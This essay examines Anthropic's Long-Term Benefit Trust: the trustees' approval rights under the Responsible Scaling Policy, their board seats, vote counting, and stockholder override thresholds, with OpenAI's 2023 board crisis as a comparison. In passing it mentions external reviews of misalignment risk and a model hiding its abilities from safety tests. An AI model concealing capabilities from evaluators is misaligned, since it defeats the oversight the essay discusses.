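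The rule about commercial dependence is looser. Anthropic rules out teams that rely "entirely" on repeat work from AI developers like itself for their income and standing, so an organisation that got most of its income from AI developers might pass. The trustees could apply a stricter standard when they decide whom to approve.

Reviewers under these rules get the report with only the redactions that the law requires or that Anthropic needs to protect its legal rights. Anthropic asks them to assess the evidence and reasoning, explain any disagreements, recommend ways to reduce the risk, and judge whether the public redactions are reasonable. They must keep confidential information secret but can otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them.

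These terms are better than some that Anthropic has used. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it. Anthropic did neither, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions during its checks. But a reviewer who knows that the company can block publication has a reason to be gentle. If the trustees requested a review under the policy, Anthropic would not have that veto.

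METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative about how far AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers go faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe in general terms what was missing. Outside readers mostly had to trust METR's judgement, and the choice of reviewer matters most in such cases.

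Outside reviews may also come too late to help the trustees. Anthropic gives reviewers the report within a week of sending it to the board and the trust, then asks for public comments within 30 days, so the trustees could wait 37 days even for a review that is on schedule. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the trustees consider a report, and may require this later.

The reviews of the August report took longer than a month. Jurkovic and colleagues published theirs 67 days after the report came out, and METR's review of the automated research section followed 16 days later. Neither seems to have followed the policy's ordinary procedure, so they didn't necessarily miss a deadline, but they suggest that a month is ambitious for such a long document. If a report needed the trustees' approval, they could withhold approval until the review arrived. Otherwise, Anthropic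 could act on its plans while the trustees waited for the review.

A late review can still lead to changes in a report. After METR reviewed the February report, Anthropic shared the changes it planned to make, and METR (2026) published an updated review that took the planned changes into account.

Outside evaluation now goes beyond what the policy requires. In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators. Anthropic linked the move to a promise it had made in September and to a White House accord it had signed. METR may well learn more this way than it could from a Risk Report alone. But it isn't clear that the trustees' right to approve reviewers extends to evaluators Anthropic engages outside the policy's review procedure.

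### Anthropic can change the rules

The trustees hold all these rights under a policy that Anthropic wrote and can change. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them "in consultation with" the trust. The procedure was the same in version 3.0. The board must give the trustees a chance to state their opinion, but it can vote against it. The policy doesn't exempt the trustees' own powers from this procedure, so the board could remove their right to approve marginal-risk reports even if five trustees objected.

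Anthropic has not set a minimum period for consulting the trustees, so consultation can be thorough or brief. The company does not have to publish their advice or explain why it rejected it. It must publish a new version of the policy by the day that version takes effect, so the public may not learn of a change until then. It also records the differences in a change log, which makes it hard to weaken a rule unnoticed.

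Changes to other parts of the policy can also affect the trustees' powers. Anthropic has adjusted the automated research threshold twice since February, in versions 3.1 and 3.4, and each time it also adjusted when an external review becomes compulsory. It described the first change as a clarification, saying it had always meant a doubling in the progress of AI capabilities, not in the productivity of researchers. That is a fair reason to edit an ambiguous sentence, but a series of reasonable edits can still change a threshold substantially.

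thezvi expects Anthropic, like other leading developers, to change a threshold or find some other way to ignore it if a model technically crosses it but seems harmless. He also expects a developer to act as if a threshold had been crossed when a model is plainly dangerous but falls just short. In his view, companies should need much stronger grounds for changing a rule when a model is about to trigger it. In November, Anthropic did declare that it had met the automated research threshold, when it could have redefined it again. That counts in the company's favour, although the July revision had already ruled out one way of meeting it.

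Anthropic defends itself by saying it needs room to adapt. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Dario Amodei gave this reason for the policy's changes in October. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an insider's personal post from the day version 3.0 came out, adds that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. On this account, people who thought the policy bound the company had misread it. That may be true, but it also means the trustees' rights under the policy were never more secure than the commitments Anthropic dropped in February.

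The trustees have more influence over these changes than the word "consultation" suggests, because they elect most of the board that votes on them. The directors they elect might well vote down an amendment that stripped the trust of its powers. Through consultation, the trustees also learn of a change while they can still lobby the directors. But directors have to use their own judgement, so the trustees cannot decide their votes. Influence over the board also doesn't help much when the Responsible Scaling Officer reads an existing rule narrowly, since an interpretation needs neither a board vote nor consultation with the trust.

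## What can the trustees do through the board of directors?

The trustees can elect and remove four of Anthropic's seven directors. Those four, voting together, could stop a release or dismiss the chief executive, powers the Responsible Scaling Policy does not give the trustees. But the trust's directors have held a majority for only a few weeks, in the spring of 2026. One of them then resigned, and the seat was still empty in late October, so the board could split three to three.

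### What Class T stock allows

The trust owns a single share of Class T stock. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), it owned 1,000 until September 2026, when Anthropic combined them into one. Anthropic's S-1 states that the share gives the trust power over its own directors, known as the Class T directors, but no vote on other matters that go to stockholders generally. The trustees therefore have no say in who fills the other three seats. If a Class T seat is empty, they cannot vote in its place.

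According to *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), the Chinese news site 凤凰网's summary of a TechCrunch report, the board's nominating committee can object when the trust fills one of its four seats, that of the "designated" director, or removes that director without alleging misconduct. Anthropic's employees then decide by vote. Daniela Amodei, the company's president, sits on the committee, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story carried by KSL. Nasdaq normally requires such committees to have only independent directors, but exempts companies that a single holder controls. Anthropic qualifies because the trust controls most of the board, and the exemption allows an executive to help challenge the trust's choice.

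The charter also entitles the trust to advance notice of some major decisions. The examples loops gives are the transfer of a sufficiently capable model and the transfer of a majority of Anthropic's shares. In 2023 Anthropic called these rights "protective provisions". Venture investors usually use that term for decisions that need their consent, but the trustees only get notice. To stop a plan, they have to persuade directors to vote against it. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal report, describes the trust as able to block important decisions. Apart from its approval rights under the policy, the trust seems able to do this mainly by persuading directors.

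An ordinary release probably doesn't count as a transfer, because customers who use Claude through Anthropic's service never get a copy of the model. The trustees might therefore get notice under this rule before Anthropic gives a powerful model to another company, but not before it launches one.

### From one seat to four

When Anthropic created the Class T stock, the board had five seats and the trust could fill one. Morley and colleagues explain that the number was to rise to two and then three as time passed or the company reached fundraising milestones. Anthropic promised the trust a majority within four years, by 2027, regardless of fundraising. Anthropic phased in the seats because it wanted time to correct an experimental design before the trustees had their full power. It also thought that a young company often works best with few people to consult, but needs more checks as it matures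 and affects more outsiders.

The fundraising route was faster. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a 2024 post about the charter, quotes a milestone that depended on the board determining that Anthropic had raised $6 billion in total. A reader replied that the company had raised $13.7 billion by November 2024. The trust could therefore probably have chosen a majority of the board at some point in 2025, but by the end of that year it had chosen only two directors. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the trust has had the right to elect four of the seven directors since February 2026.

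| Director elected by the trust | Joined | Left | Experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jay Kreps | May 2024 | May 2026 | Co-founder and chief executive of the data software company Confluent |
| Reed Hastings | May 2025 | | Co-founder of Netflix |
| Chris Liddell | February 2026 | | Former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors, and former White House official |
| Vas Narasimhan | April 2026 | | Physician and chief executive of the drug company Novartis |

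In its announcement, Anthropic did not say that the trust had chosen Liddell, but loops infers that it had because stockholders had filled the seats that were not the trust's. Those seats belong to Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Yasmin Razavi, a partner at the investment firm Spark Capital. Before the listing, common stockholders elected the Amodeis, and investors with preferred stock elected Razavi. Stockholders now elect all three directors in a general vote, and the founders control a slim majority of the votes.

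Narasimhan's arrival gave the trust four of the seven directors, but Kreps left the following month. loops presumes that he had a conflict of interest. The trust did not replace him quickly, and 凤凰网 still counted one vacancy on October 28. Anthropic announced no new director between filing the S-1 and starting its investor roadshow on November 10, so the seat was probably still empty when the shares began trading, almost six months after Kreps left.

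The trustees may have had good reasons to search slowly, since a badly chosen director could do more harm than a vacancy. But while they searched, between Kreps's departure and the listing, the company adopted version 3.4 of the policy, published a Risk Report, and released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. The board had to approve the new version of the policy, and the trust had chosen only half of the directors then in office.

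### Business directors and AI safety

None of the four directors the trust has chosen made a career in AI safety. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a 2024 post written after two AI safety experts had left the trust, raised the concern that the remaining trustees would not replace those two with similar experts and were choosing directors from outside the field.

The directors' backgrounds could matter a great deal in a dispute about a particular model. In October, the board's safety and risk committee consisted of Narasimhan and Liddell. Neither has a background in the research that would help him judge whether tests can detect a model hiding its abilities. If Anthropic's staff told them that a model wasn't doing this, they would have to rely on the staff or ask a trustee or an outside reviewer for a second opinion.

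The trust's directors are supposed to be a majority of Anthropic's board, so they also have to govern the rest of the company. Zinner reports that Anthropic has roughly $900 billion in spending commitments, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with about $70.7 billion due in the year after September 30, 2026. A board of AI researchers might struggle to judge those contracts, or to find a new chief executive if it had to. It might also be easier for executives to pressure. Executives who want to launch a model can always say that a delay would ruin the business, and a director who has run a large company is better placed to tell whether they are exaggerating.

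Narasimhan's career is relevant because he has worked under rules that keep a product off the market until the evidence for it is good enough. When he joined, Anthropic quoted Daniela Amodei on his role in developing more than 35 new medicines in one of the world's most regulated industries. But a drug company has to convince a regulator, while Anthropic's executives only have to convince themselves under the policy. A director used to needing a regulator's approval may not notice its absence.

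These are good reasons for most of the four to have business experience, but they don't explain why none is a specialist in AI safety. The trustees could easily correct this by appointing one to the empty seat. OpenAI's nonprofit foundation made such an appointment in September 2026, when it put Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had been one of Anthropic's first trustees, on its own board. He also attends meetings of OpenAI's commercial board as a non-voting observer.

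### Counting the votes

If the directors elected by the trust wanted to delay a release and the rest of the board wanted to go ahead, a single seat could decide the outcome. There is no public record of such a split.

With seven directors, the trust's four can outvote the other three, but the delay fails if one of the four sides with the executives. With six directors, the vote is tied at three to three. Under the pre-listing charter that loops describes, the chief executive then breaks the tie, as long as he is a director and has no conflict of interest in the matter. Dario Amodei could therefore settle a dispute about a release that he had approved himself.

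A proposal normally fails on a tied vote, so the directors who wanted a delay would have lost even without this rule. The tie-break matters more when the executives need the board's approval. If they proposed weakening the Responsible Scaling Policy and all three of the trust's directors voted against it, Amodei could break the tie and pass the change. He could still do so today only if the company's new charter kept the rule.

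He would presumably have a conflict of interest in a vote on his own dismissal, so he could not use the tie-break. But his opponents would have only three of the six votes, which isn't a majority unless the conflict also stopped him from casting his ordinary vote.

Under earlier versions of the charter, the company needed the approval of either the investors' director or 61% of the board on certain matters listed in a private agreement. The trust's majority would have fallen just short, at 60% with three directors out of five or 57% with four out of seven, and would have needed support from at least one director the trust had not elected. loops found no such rule in the charter of September 2026, but thought the investors' director probably still had some powers under a separate private agreement. Another contract, the Voting Agreement, might have limited whom the trust could appoint. Anthropic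 had not published either agreement when loops wrote in early October.

### How the trustees could stop a release

Suppose Anthropic plans to launch a model in two weeks. At a briefing, the trustees learn that some staff doubt the safety tests, and the trustees want the company to wait.

The trustees would probably begin by asking for the evidence. According to Morley and colleagues, a separate agreement with the company lets them request any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose. Anthropic can refuse for reasons such as protecting confidential customer information or avoiding a clearly unreasonable expense. The trustees could use this right to ask for internal criticism of the model's risk analysis, even when the policy doesn't require Anthropic to send it. They could then call Hastings, the board's lead independent director, or the two members of its safety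 and risk committee. None of this needs a vote, and it could take a few days. If the directors ask hard questions, the executives may well agree to a short delay, because it would harm them much less than a fight with their own board.

If the executives refuse, the directors could vote on the release. Anthropic's rules do not clearly give them this decision. The policy leaves it to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, and *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, had seen no explicit requirement to defer to the board on such questions. Under Delaware law, however, executives run a company under the direction of its board, so a majority of directors can make the decision themselves. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it expected the board to make "the decisions of consequence on the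 path to transformative AI".

OpenAI has settled this question in an agreement with California's attorney general, which lets the safety committee of its nonprofit halt a release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. Before Anthropic's directors could stop a release, they might have to argue about whether they had the authority to do so. They could avoid this by adopting a rule in advance that no model above a certain capability level may launch without a board vote. Adopting the rule would take the same four votes as stopping one release, and it would apply to every later release above that level.

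Directors can meet by telephone, so a vote might take a day or two if the company's bylaws allow such short notice. A Class T director who disagreed with the trustees would be a harder problem. The trustees could remove that director, perhaps within days, since nobody else holds Class T stock, but the trust would have one fewer vote on the board until it found a successor. On a full board, the removal would turn a possible four-to-three majority into a tie. If one of the trust's seats were already empty, the removal would leave its directors outnumbered three to two.

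The trustees would therefore need a replacement ready. They went more than five months without filling Kreps's seat, and the launch in this example is two weeks away. Replacing the designated director might also mean waiting for an employee vote, and a new director would need time to understand the dispute. Trustees who kept a vetted candidate in reserve could move much faster. Without one, they could influence the next few releases by replacing directors, but it would be too late to affect this launch.

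A board majority could also vote at a single meeting to dismiss Amodei as chief executive, either for ignoring its instructions or because it had lost confidence in him. But the trustees cannot remove him as a director, because the trust does not elect his seat. Unless he resigned or the stockholders removed him, the majority would have to run the company and find a successor while he still had a vote on the board and his sister still chaired it.

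### Why the trustees cannot give orders

All of this assumes that the trust's directors agree with the trustees. A Delaware director owes duties to the company and its stockholders as a whole, no matter who elected that director. The trustees can argue that a launch is dangerous, and they can refuse to keep a director who disagrees. But a director who thought the model was safe and voted to delay the launch just to keep the seat would be putting personal advantage ahead of those duties.

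Because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a director who shares the trustees' concern could defend a careful but expensive decision to wait more easily in court than a director of an ordinary company could.

In 2023, Anthropic described most of its future directors as accountable to the trust "as well as to stockholders". In practice, that accountability is strongest when the trustees choose a director or decide whether to keep one. The trustees may never need to threaten to replace directors if they choose people who already take catastrophic risks seriously and make sure those people hear bad news early. Replacing directors who trust the executives' judgement would probably take too long to stop a launch.

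### The precedent of OpenAI's board

OpenAI's directors tried the most drastic of these steps in November 2023, when a nonprofit board controlled the company and no investor could outvote it. On November 17 they dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, for not being "consistently candid" with them. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered to hire them. Four days after his dismissal Altman was back, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving the board.

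Neither the employees nor Microsoft had a vote, but they won because the directors would otherwise have been left in charge of a company with almost no staff.

Anthropic's directors could face the same threat, because its researchers can find other jobs easily and many may be loyal to the founders. Its biggest outside investors also have leverage that doesn't depend on votes. According to Zinner, Amazon and Google held 14.6% and 13.4% of the stock after the offering, all of it without a general vote. But suppliers that own Anthropic's stock also have contracts that govern when the company can draw financing and what happens if it fails to pay rent. Zinner points out that having these rights doesn't show that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic. The cash from the share sale should also make the company less dependent on any one supplier for a while.

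TechCrunch's report, as 凤凰网 summarises it, suggests that Anthropic has turned the employee power seen at OpenAI into a formal rule by giving staff a vote on the designated director. A vote is a calmer way to settle a dispute than a threat to resign, but the trust needs all four of its directors to outvote the other three. If staff sided with the executives over the designated director's seat, they could take away the trust's majority without anyone leaving the company.

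OpenAI's experience is a strong warning about dismissing a popular chief executive, but much weaker evidence about what would happen if directors postponed a launch over safety. An independent review found that a breakdown in trust, not concern about AI safety, led to Altman's dismissal. OpenAI's directors also gave the staff very little explanation. Anthropic's directors might be able to point to a flaw in a Risk Report or to a critical external review, and they could ask for a month's delay instead of the chief executive's departure. Some employees joined Anthropic because they worry about dangerous AI, and they might support a delay if they thought the evidence was good.

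If Anthropic's directors resigned under pressure, the trustees could elect replacements who shared their view. The executives' supporters would then have to win over the trustees too, or gather a stockholder majority large enough to change the trust's powers. OpenAI's directors, by contrast, chose their own successors, so once they gave in, they could negotiate away control of the board.

OpenAI has since reorganised, and its nonprofit foundation can now appoint and remove every director of the commercial company, which is more than Anthropic's trust can do. But many of the foundation's directors also sit on the commercial board. Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor of tax law at Loyola Law School, told Stokel-Walker that it is hard for people in that position "not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Anthropic's trustees are separate from its directors, so they can judge board decisions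 they did not make.

Dario Amodei could make a repeat of OpenAI's crisis less likely by publicly promising not to rally the staff against a board that overruled or dismissed him. Nobody could enforce the promise in court, but employees would have heard it before any dispute began, and he would find it harder to ask for their help.

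## Who can amend or end the trust's powers?

Until Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, a large enough majority of its stockholders could change or end the trust's powers without the trustees' consent, according to the company and its lawyers. The charter in force in 2024 required 75% of the votes, and the threshold rose to 85% in November 2025. The charter also included a second route that might require far fewer votes. The Trust Agreement probably contained further rules, but Anthropic had not published it, so outsiders could not tell how easily stockholders could remove the trustees.

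The stockholder override affects any action the trustees might take on a dangerous model. If the trustees elect directors who hold back a profitable release, stockholders who lose money may be able to take away the trustees' right to elect directors.

### A failsafe for stockholders

In 2023 Morley and colleagues described three ways to change the trust's rights. The trustees could agree on a change with the stockholders or, until the trust gained the power to elect most of the board, with the directors. A supermajority of stockholders, well above half, could also make the change alone.

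The lawyers don't explain why the directors' route had an end date, but there is an obvious reason. Once the trustees choose most of the directors, they could have those directors approve an increase in the trust's powers without giving the stockholders a say.

The stockholders' route to amending or ending the trust's powers was described as "a kind of failsafe against the actions of the Voting Trustees". The trustees elect their own successors, so no outside vote would remove them if they stopped doing the job, fell under someone's influence, or used their board seats for a cause that had little to do with AI. Investors were being asked to put billions of dollars into a company whose board they would not control, under an untried design, and the failsafe gave them recourse if that design went wrong. The word "failsafe" can mislead, because the provision protects stockholders from the trustees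 but does not protect the public from the company.

According to Anthropic's *The Long Term Benefit Trust*, the required majority was supposed to grow as the trust's power was gradually phased in. The lawyers' reasons were that the company would learn from experience whether the trust worked, and that a firm commitment would matter more as the company's technology became more powerful.

### Suing the trustees

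The company and some groups of long-standing stockholders can also go to court to enforce the Trust Agreement. The lawyers did not say how large a stake those groups need or how long they must have held it.

Stockholders with enough votes need no reason to use the override, so they could end the trust's powers simply because they disliked a decision. But to enforce the Trust Agreement, they would need to persuade a court that the trustees had broken it.

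Suppose the trustees replace a director to delay a release, and an investor sues. The investor would probably struggle if the trustees could point to a real danger, because the trust's purpose includes the interests of people affected by the company. But the purpose also mentions the pursuit of profit, and the investor might argue that the trustees had ignored it. In 2024, a reader of the charter asked whether the trustees have a positive duty to make sure Anthropic makes money, a question only the Trust Agreement could settle.

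Trustees would be much more likely to be sued for being cautious than for being passive. A delay costs investors money, which gives them a reason to sue. If the trustees approved a weak Risk Report, investors would lose nothing in the short run, and the company would be unlikely to sue the trustees for agreeing with it.

### The argument that the trust might be powerless

Zach Stein-Perlman tracked the safety practices of AI companies on his website, AI Lab Watch. In May 2024, he argued in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* that Anthropic had not shown the trust could do anything its stockholders disliked.

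At the time, Anthropic had said only that "sufficiently large supermajorities" could change the trust, which might have meant two thirds of the votes or 95%. The public also didn't know who held those votes. Amazon and Google had both invested heavily, and if a few large investors held most of the voting stock, they might reach the threshold without anyone else's support. Stein-Perlman also worried that the enforcement clause gave investors a second way to control the trustees.

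He added that stockholders might never need to use the override. If the trustees expected to lose their powers after an unpopular decision, they might not make it. An outsider would then see that the trust had never been overruled, but could not tell whether the trustees were acting independently or avoiding decisions that might lose them their powers.

Stein-Perlman took Anthropic's silence as evidence that the terms were weak. Publishing a percentage would have almost no downside for the company, he reasoned, so it was probably withholding the number because it looked bad. This was a fair suspicion but not strong evidence, since companies routinely keep agreements with their investors private. He objected to Anthropic taking credit for the trust while hiding the terms that would show whether it deserved any. As a compromise, he suggested letting an auditor read the Trust Agreement and publish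 an opinion of it. He did not argue that the trustees should have as much power as possible, and he accepted that some other group might need power over them.

### What the charter required

Stein-Perlman obtained Anthropic's charter from the State of Delaware and published its amendment thresholds in June 2024 in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*. Stockholders could change the parts of the charter that protect the trust by meeting either of two thresholds.

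The simpler test counted all voting stock together. It required 75% of the votes until November 2025 and 85% after that. The increase was due one year after the trust gained the right to elect a majority of the board, which Stein-Perlman dated to November 2024.

Under the other test, three groups voted separately: the founders, the investors who held stock from the Series A funding round, and the holders of other voting preferred stock. (Investors in private companies usually buy preferred stock, which typically gives them priority over ordinary stockholders if the company is sold.) Each group had to approve by its own margin, and no one else's votes counted.

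The second test could be much easier to pass. The table uses an invented division of 100 votes across Anthropic's stock, because the real division was not public.

| Group | Votes in the example | Needed until November 2025 | Needed from November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders | 40 | A majority: more than 20 | 75%: 30 |
| Series A investors | 20 | A majority: more than 10 | 50%: 10 |
| Other voting preferred stock | 20 | A majority: more than 10 | 75%: 15 |
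| Everyone else, such as employees | 20 | None | None |
| Total | 100 | Just over 40 | 55 |

Under the 85% test, holders of just over 15% of the votes can block a change. In this example, the employees and other small holders could do so with their 20 votes. But the founders and investors could then pass the change under the second test with as few as 55 votes, and the employees could not stop them.

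To be sure of stopping an override, opponents would have to defeat both tests. In the example, the founders would need only 16 of their 40 votes to do this. If the holders of those votes refused, the 85% test would fail because only 84 votes would be left, and the group test would fail because holders of more than a quarter of the founders' stock had refused. Series A investors could also block both tests, but they would need 16 of their 20 votes.

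This makes "85%" a poor summary of how secure the trust was. Agreement between the founders and most of the investors who had votes may have been enough, although the figure sounds as if almost everyone had to agree.

The charter also required at least 75% of the board to approve any change to these provisions, and this protection could matter more. On a board of six or seven, two votes against would be enough to stop a change. For its first two years, until Reed Hastings joined in May 2025, the trust had only one director of its own and would have needed another director's vote to stop one. If the rule was still in the charter in 2026, any two of the trust's directors could have blocked a change, however many stockholders wanted it. Stockholders could not have replaced those directors either, because only the trust can remove them.

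Stein-Perlman noticed that the thresholds in the charter did not quite match Anthropic's description. The company had said that the required majorities would rise while the trust's power was phasing in, but the figures in the charter rose only once, a year after the phase-in had finished. He thought the description would be misleading if it referred to the charter, but that it might refer to the Trust Agreement instead. However, Morley and colleagues say that the charter, the Trust Agreement and the other main contracts all use the same amendment procedures. If so, the percentages in the charter and the Trust Agreement should match, but this could not be checked without the Trust Agreement.

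### Which investors had votes?

The thresholds are hard to interpret without knowing who held the voting stock. The charter excluded non-voting preferred stock and any votes attached to the trust's own Class T stock from both tests.

This excluded the investors who had seemed most threatening. Brian Israel, then Anthropic's general counsel, said in 2024 that neither Amazon nor Google owned voting shares and that they would not count towards any supermajority. He said the same of the Series B stock, much of which the cryptocurrency exchange FTX had bought before it collapsed. Zinner reports that Amazon and Google still had no general vote after the listing.

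Leaving them out also gave everyone else's shares more weight. If 30% of a company's stock has no vote, then 15% of the votes is only 10.5% of the stock. A group of founders or early investors could block the 85% test with a fairly small part of the company. A group that wanted to use the override would also need fewer shares than the percentages suggest.

It is hard to say who had votes besides the founders and the Series A investors. The Series A raised $124 million in 2021 from backers including Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who has long supported work on the dangers of AI. If those investors kept their shares, the group test gave a veto to some people who had probably invested partly because of Anthropic's stance on safety. But the test required approval from only half the Series A stock, so one or two worried investors might not have been able to block a change.

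Holdings from later rounds are less clear. Stein-Perlman tried to work them out from public information and gave up. For example, some Series C shares had votes and some didn't, and he could not tell which investors had which. Even so, he learned enough to change his mind about the thresholds, which he now tentatively called "super reasonable".

The holders could also change. loops found that a simple majority of the board could issue more of the stock that the charter had already authorised, although some kinds of issue triggered protections for existing investors unless the investors' director approved. New voting shares could change the result of an override vote. If opponents held 20 of 100 votes, they could defeat the 85% test. If the company then issued 34 new votes to allies who wanted the override, the opponents would hold 20 of 134, or just under 15%, and would lose.

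From July 2024 the trust was entitled to five days' notice before Anthropic sold or transferred stock carrying at least half of the total voting power. The sale in this example would carry only a quarter, so the rule would not apply. Stein-Perlman thought he would have preferred a threshold of 2%, but said he did not know how much trouble that would cause the company. The trust's best defence against new shares was its directors' votes on the board, but this defence was weak because those directors almost always lacked a majority.

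### What Stein-Perlman changed his mind about

Stein-Perlman read the charter, found nothing bad in it, and called this "a small positive update". Over the following months, he dropped or softened several of his worries.

He had feared that the enforcement clause was a loophole. Someone he described as independent told him that such clauses are normal in Delaware and matter only if the trustees break the rules. He welcomed this but had not verified it. It fits the lawyers' account, which cites the Delaware statute that allows such a trust to name people who can enforce it. Investors could still use the clause to threaten the trustees, but they would need a plausible claim that the trustees had done wrong.

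His remaining requests were modest. He wanted Anthropic to promise to announce major changes to the trust promptly, and to publish the Trust Agreement or let a trusted outsider read it under a confidentiality agreement. Prompt announcements would fill a gap, because an amendment to a private trust agreement leaves no public record, while anyone can order a copy of an amended charter from Delaware. No override before the listing is publicly known, but the public record would not necessarily have shown one.

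Stein-Perlman's critique is therefore only partly right. The public could not judge the trust from what Anthropic had published in May 2024, and still could not judge the Trust Agreement for more than two years. But Amazon and Google could not simply vote the trust out of existence, and the thresholds were higher than he had reason to fear.

### An override outside the charter

In October 2026, loops read the newest version of the charter, which Anthropic had amended a few weeks earlier, and found nothing that allowed other stockholders to override the trust. The charter did allow the Class T stock to become ordinary common stock, which would have ended the trust's special right to elect directors. But this required both the trust's consent and a supermajority of several classes of stock.

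loops concluded that any way of dismantling the trust without its consent had to be in the Trust Agreement. This is a sensible inference, because Anthropic and its lawyers had both said that such a power existed. There are several ways it could work. The agreement might let a supermajority of stockholders dismiss the trustees, or give them orders, or dissolve the trust outright. It might also oblige the trustees to consent to a conversion whenever enough stockholders asked for one. The charter's requirement of consent would then be satisfied on paper, even though the trustees had no choice.

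The 2024 charter fits this reading less well. It contained a threshold for changing the trust's protections, which looks like an override, though one that needed the board's support. Stein-Perlman noticed a clause that seemed to prevent Anthropic from taking away the trust's powers while the Class T stock existed. He called his own interpretation crazy and dismissed it, assuming he had misunderstood. His interpretation may have been correct, in which case the charter protected the trust more strongly than he thought. Or Anthropic may have changed the text between 2024 and 2026. Both loops and Stein-Perlman read a long legal document without the accompanying contracts, and Stein-Perlman said he lacked the background to spot a hidden loophole.

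If the override was in the Trust Agreement, the charter's protections might not have helped the trustees much, because the trust's directors could refuse to amend the charter, but an amendment to a separate agreement might not need their approval. One of Stein-Perlman's readers asked how stockholders would call a vote against the trust once its directors controlled the board. If the board had to call it, those directors could delay or refuse. If stockholders only had to sign a document, a few large stockholders could complete the override in days, perhaps while a release was still delayed.

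Investors in the public offering faced the same uncertainty. On October 22, four days before Anthropic filed its S-1, Bilanz reported that executives had been courting stock market investors while the trust's terms remained undisclosed. loops pointed out that the trust itself did not have to make public filings. loops thought Anthropic might publish the agreement as part of the listing, but should do so straight away. Some details, such as the trustees' access to information about models, might have been sensitive. But the company was asking the public to rely on the trust, and it is hard to see how publishing the rules for amending it would have done harm.

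### The case for letting investors remove trustees

Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, and Idan Reiter, a Harvard doctoral researcher, defend the override in their 2026 paper, *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*. According to *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026), they compare Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic, three companies that gave people responsible for protecting a mission the power to overrule investors.

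When the consumer goods company Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed that independent directors would protect the brand's social mission and choose their own successors. In 2021, against Unilever's wishes, those directors announced they would not renew the licence of the company that sold Ben & Jerry's in Israel. Several American states sold pension fund holdings in Unilever, and its market value fell by more than $20 billion over the following months, though other causes may have contributed. In 2022 Unilever gave the Israeli company permanent rights to sell the ice cream, the opposite of what the directors wanted. Unilever later spun off its entire ice cream business.

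Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI, where the board lost its safety-minded directors because of the failed dismissal of Sam Altman, and some of the leading safety researchers later left too. Fried argues, without accusing the directors of bad faith, that people nobody can remove may go too far, hurt the investors, and leave their own cause worse off.

Fried thinks Anthropic has the better design because a supermajority of investors can end the trust and remove the directors it appointed. He calls this a kill switch and expects that trustees who know about it will "back off" if investors strongly object. They could still push the company in a certain direction, but not too far. The trust is also weaker than OpenAI's foundation because it chooses only a majority of the board. Fried thinks the foundation's directors are hardly more constrained now than OpenAI's directors were in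 2023.

Fried and Stein-Perlman both expect the threat of an override to make the trustees hold back, but they differ on whether that is good. Fried is thinking of reckless trustees who would damage the company and their own cause. Stein-Perlman is thinking of trustees who are right about a danger but keep quiet because acting would cost investors too much.

The paper's evidence for the override is thin. It compares only three companies, and Fried acknowledges that Anthropic's arrangement is untested. He would want to see it work for 10 or 15 years before expecting other companies to copy it. The two failures also show that investors and staff could defeat a mission board without formal power to remove it. Unilever did so by selling the rights, and OpenAI's employees by threatening to leave. Anthropic's trustees would face similar pressure even without the override, so their power would still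 be limited, though a formal vote might be more orderly than that kind of fight.

There is still a good argument for having some way to remove the trustees. Five people who choose their own successors could become careless or fanatical, and the public cannot vote them out. But the override gives this job to stockholders, even though Anthropic created the trust because stockholders' interests can conflict with the public's.

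Other arrangements could hold trustees to account without relying on investors. State attorneys general oversee charities in the United States, and Fried notes that they still require OpenAI's foundation to focus on safety and security. Anthropic's trust has no such supervisor because it is not a charity. Anthropic could have let stockholders remove trustees only after a court found that the trustees had neglected their purpose. Or it could have kept the stockholders' override but delayed its effect by six months, so that they could not use it to win a dispute over a particular release.

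### When the threat would matter

The override would probably not deter the trustees from most actions. Requesting an external review, or electing a director who knows about AI safety, would do investors very little harm. Few stockholders would abolish the trust over a month's delay to one model, and abolishing it could embarrass the company and anger its staff. One Anthropic employee has written publicly that abolishing the trust without a good replacement would be a reason to resign.

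If the trust's directors stopped Anthropic from releasing new models for a year while competitors carried on, investors could lose much of their money, and an 85% vote might no longer be so hard to get. The trustees would therefore be least secure when they believed a danger was serious enough to justify the largest losses.

The founders' position makes this worse. With enough of the vote, they could protect the trust from investors by refusing to support an override under either test. But in a dispute over whether a model is safe, the trustees would be challenging a decision by Dario Amodei, one of the founders, and the others might well agree with him and vote to override the trust. Before the listing, they would still have needed investors' votes to do this. Under the new share structure, they can do it with the employees' support instead, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Files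 Its S-1*.

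## What would the stock market listing change?

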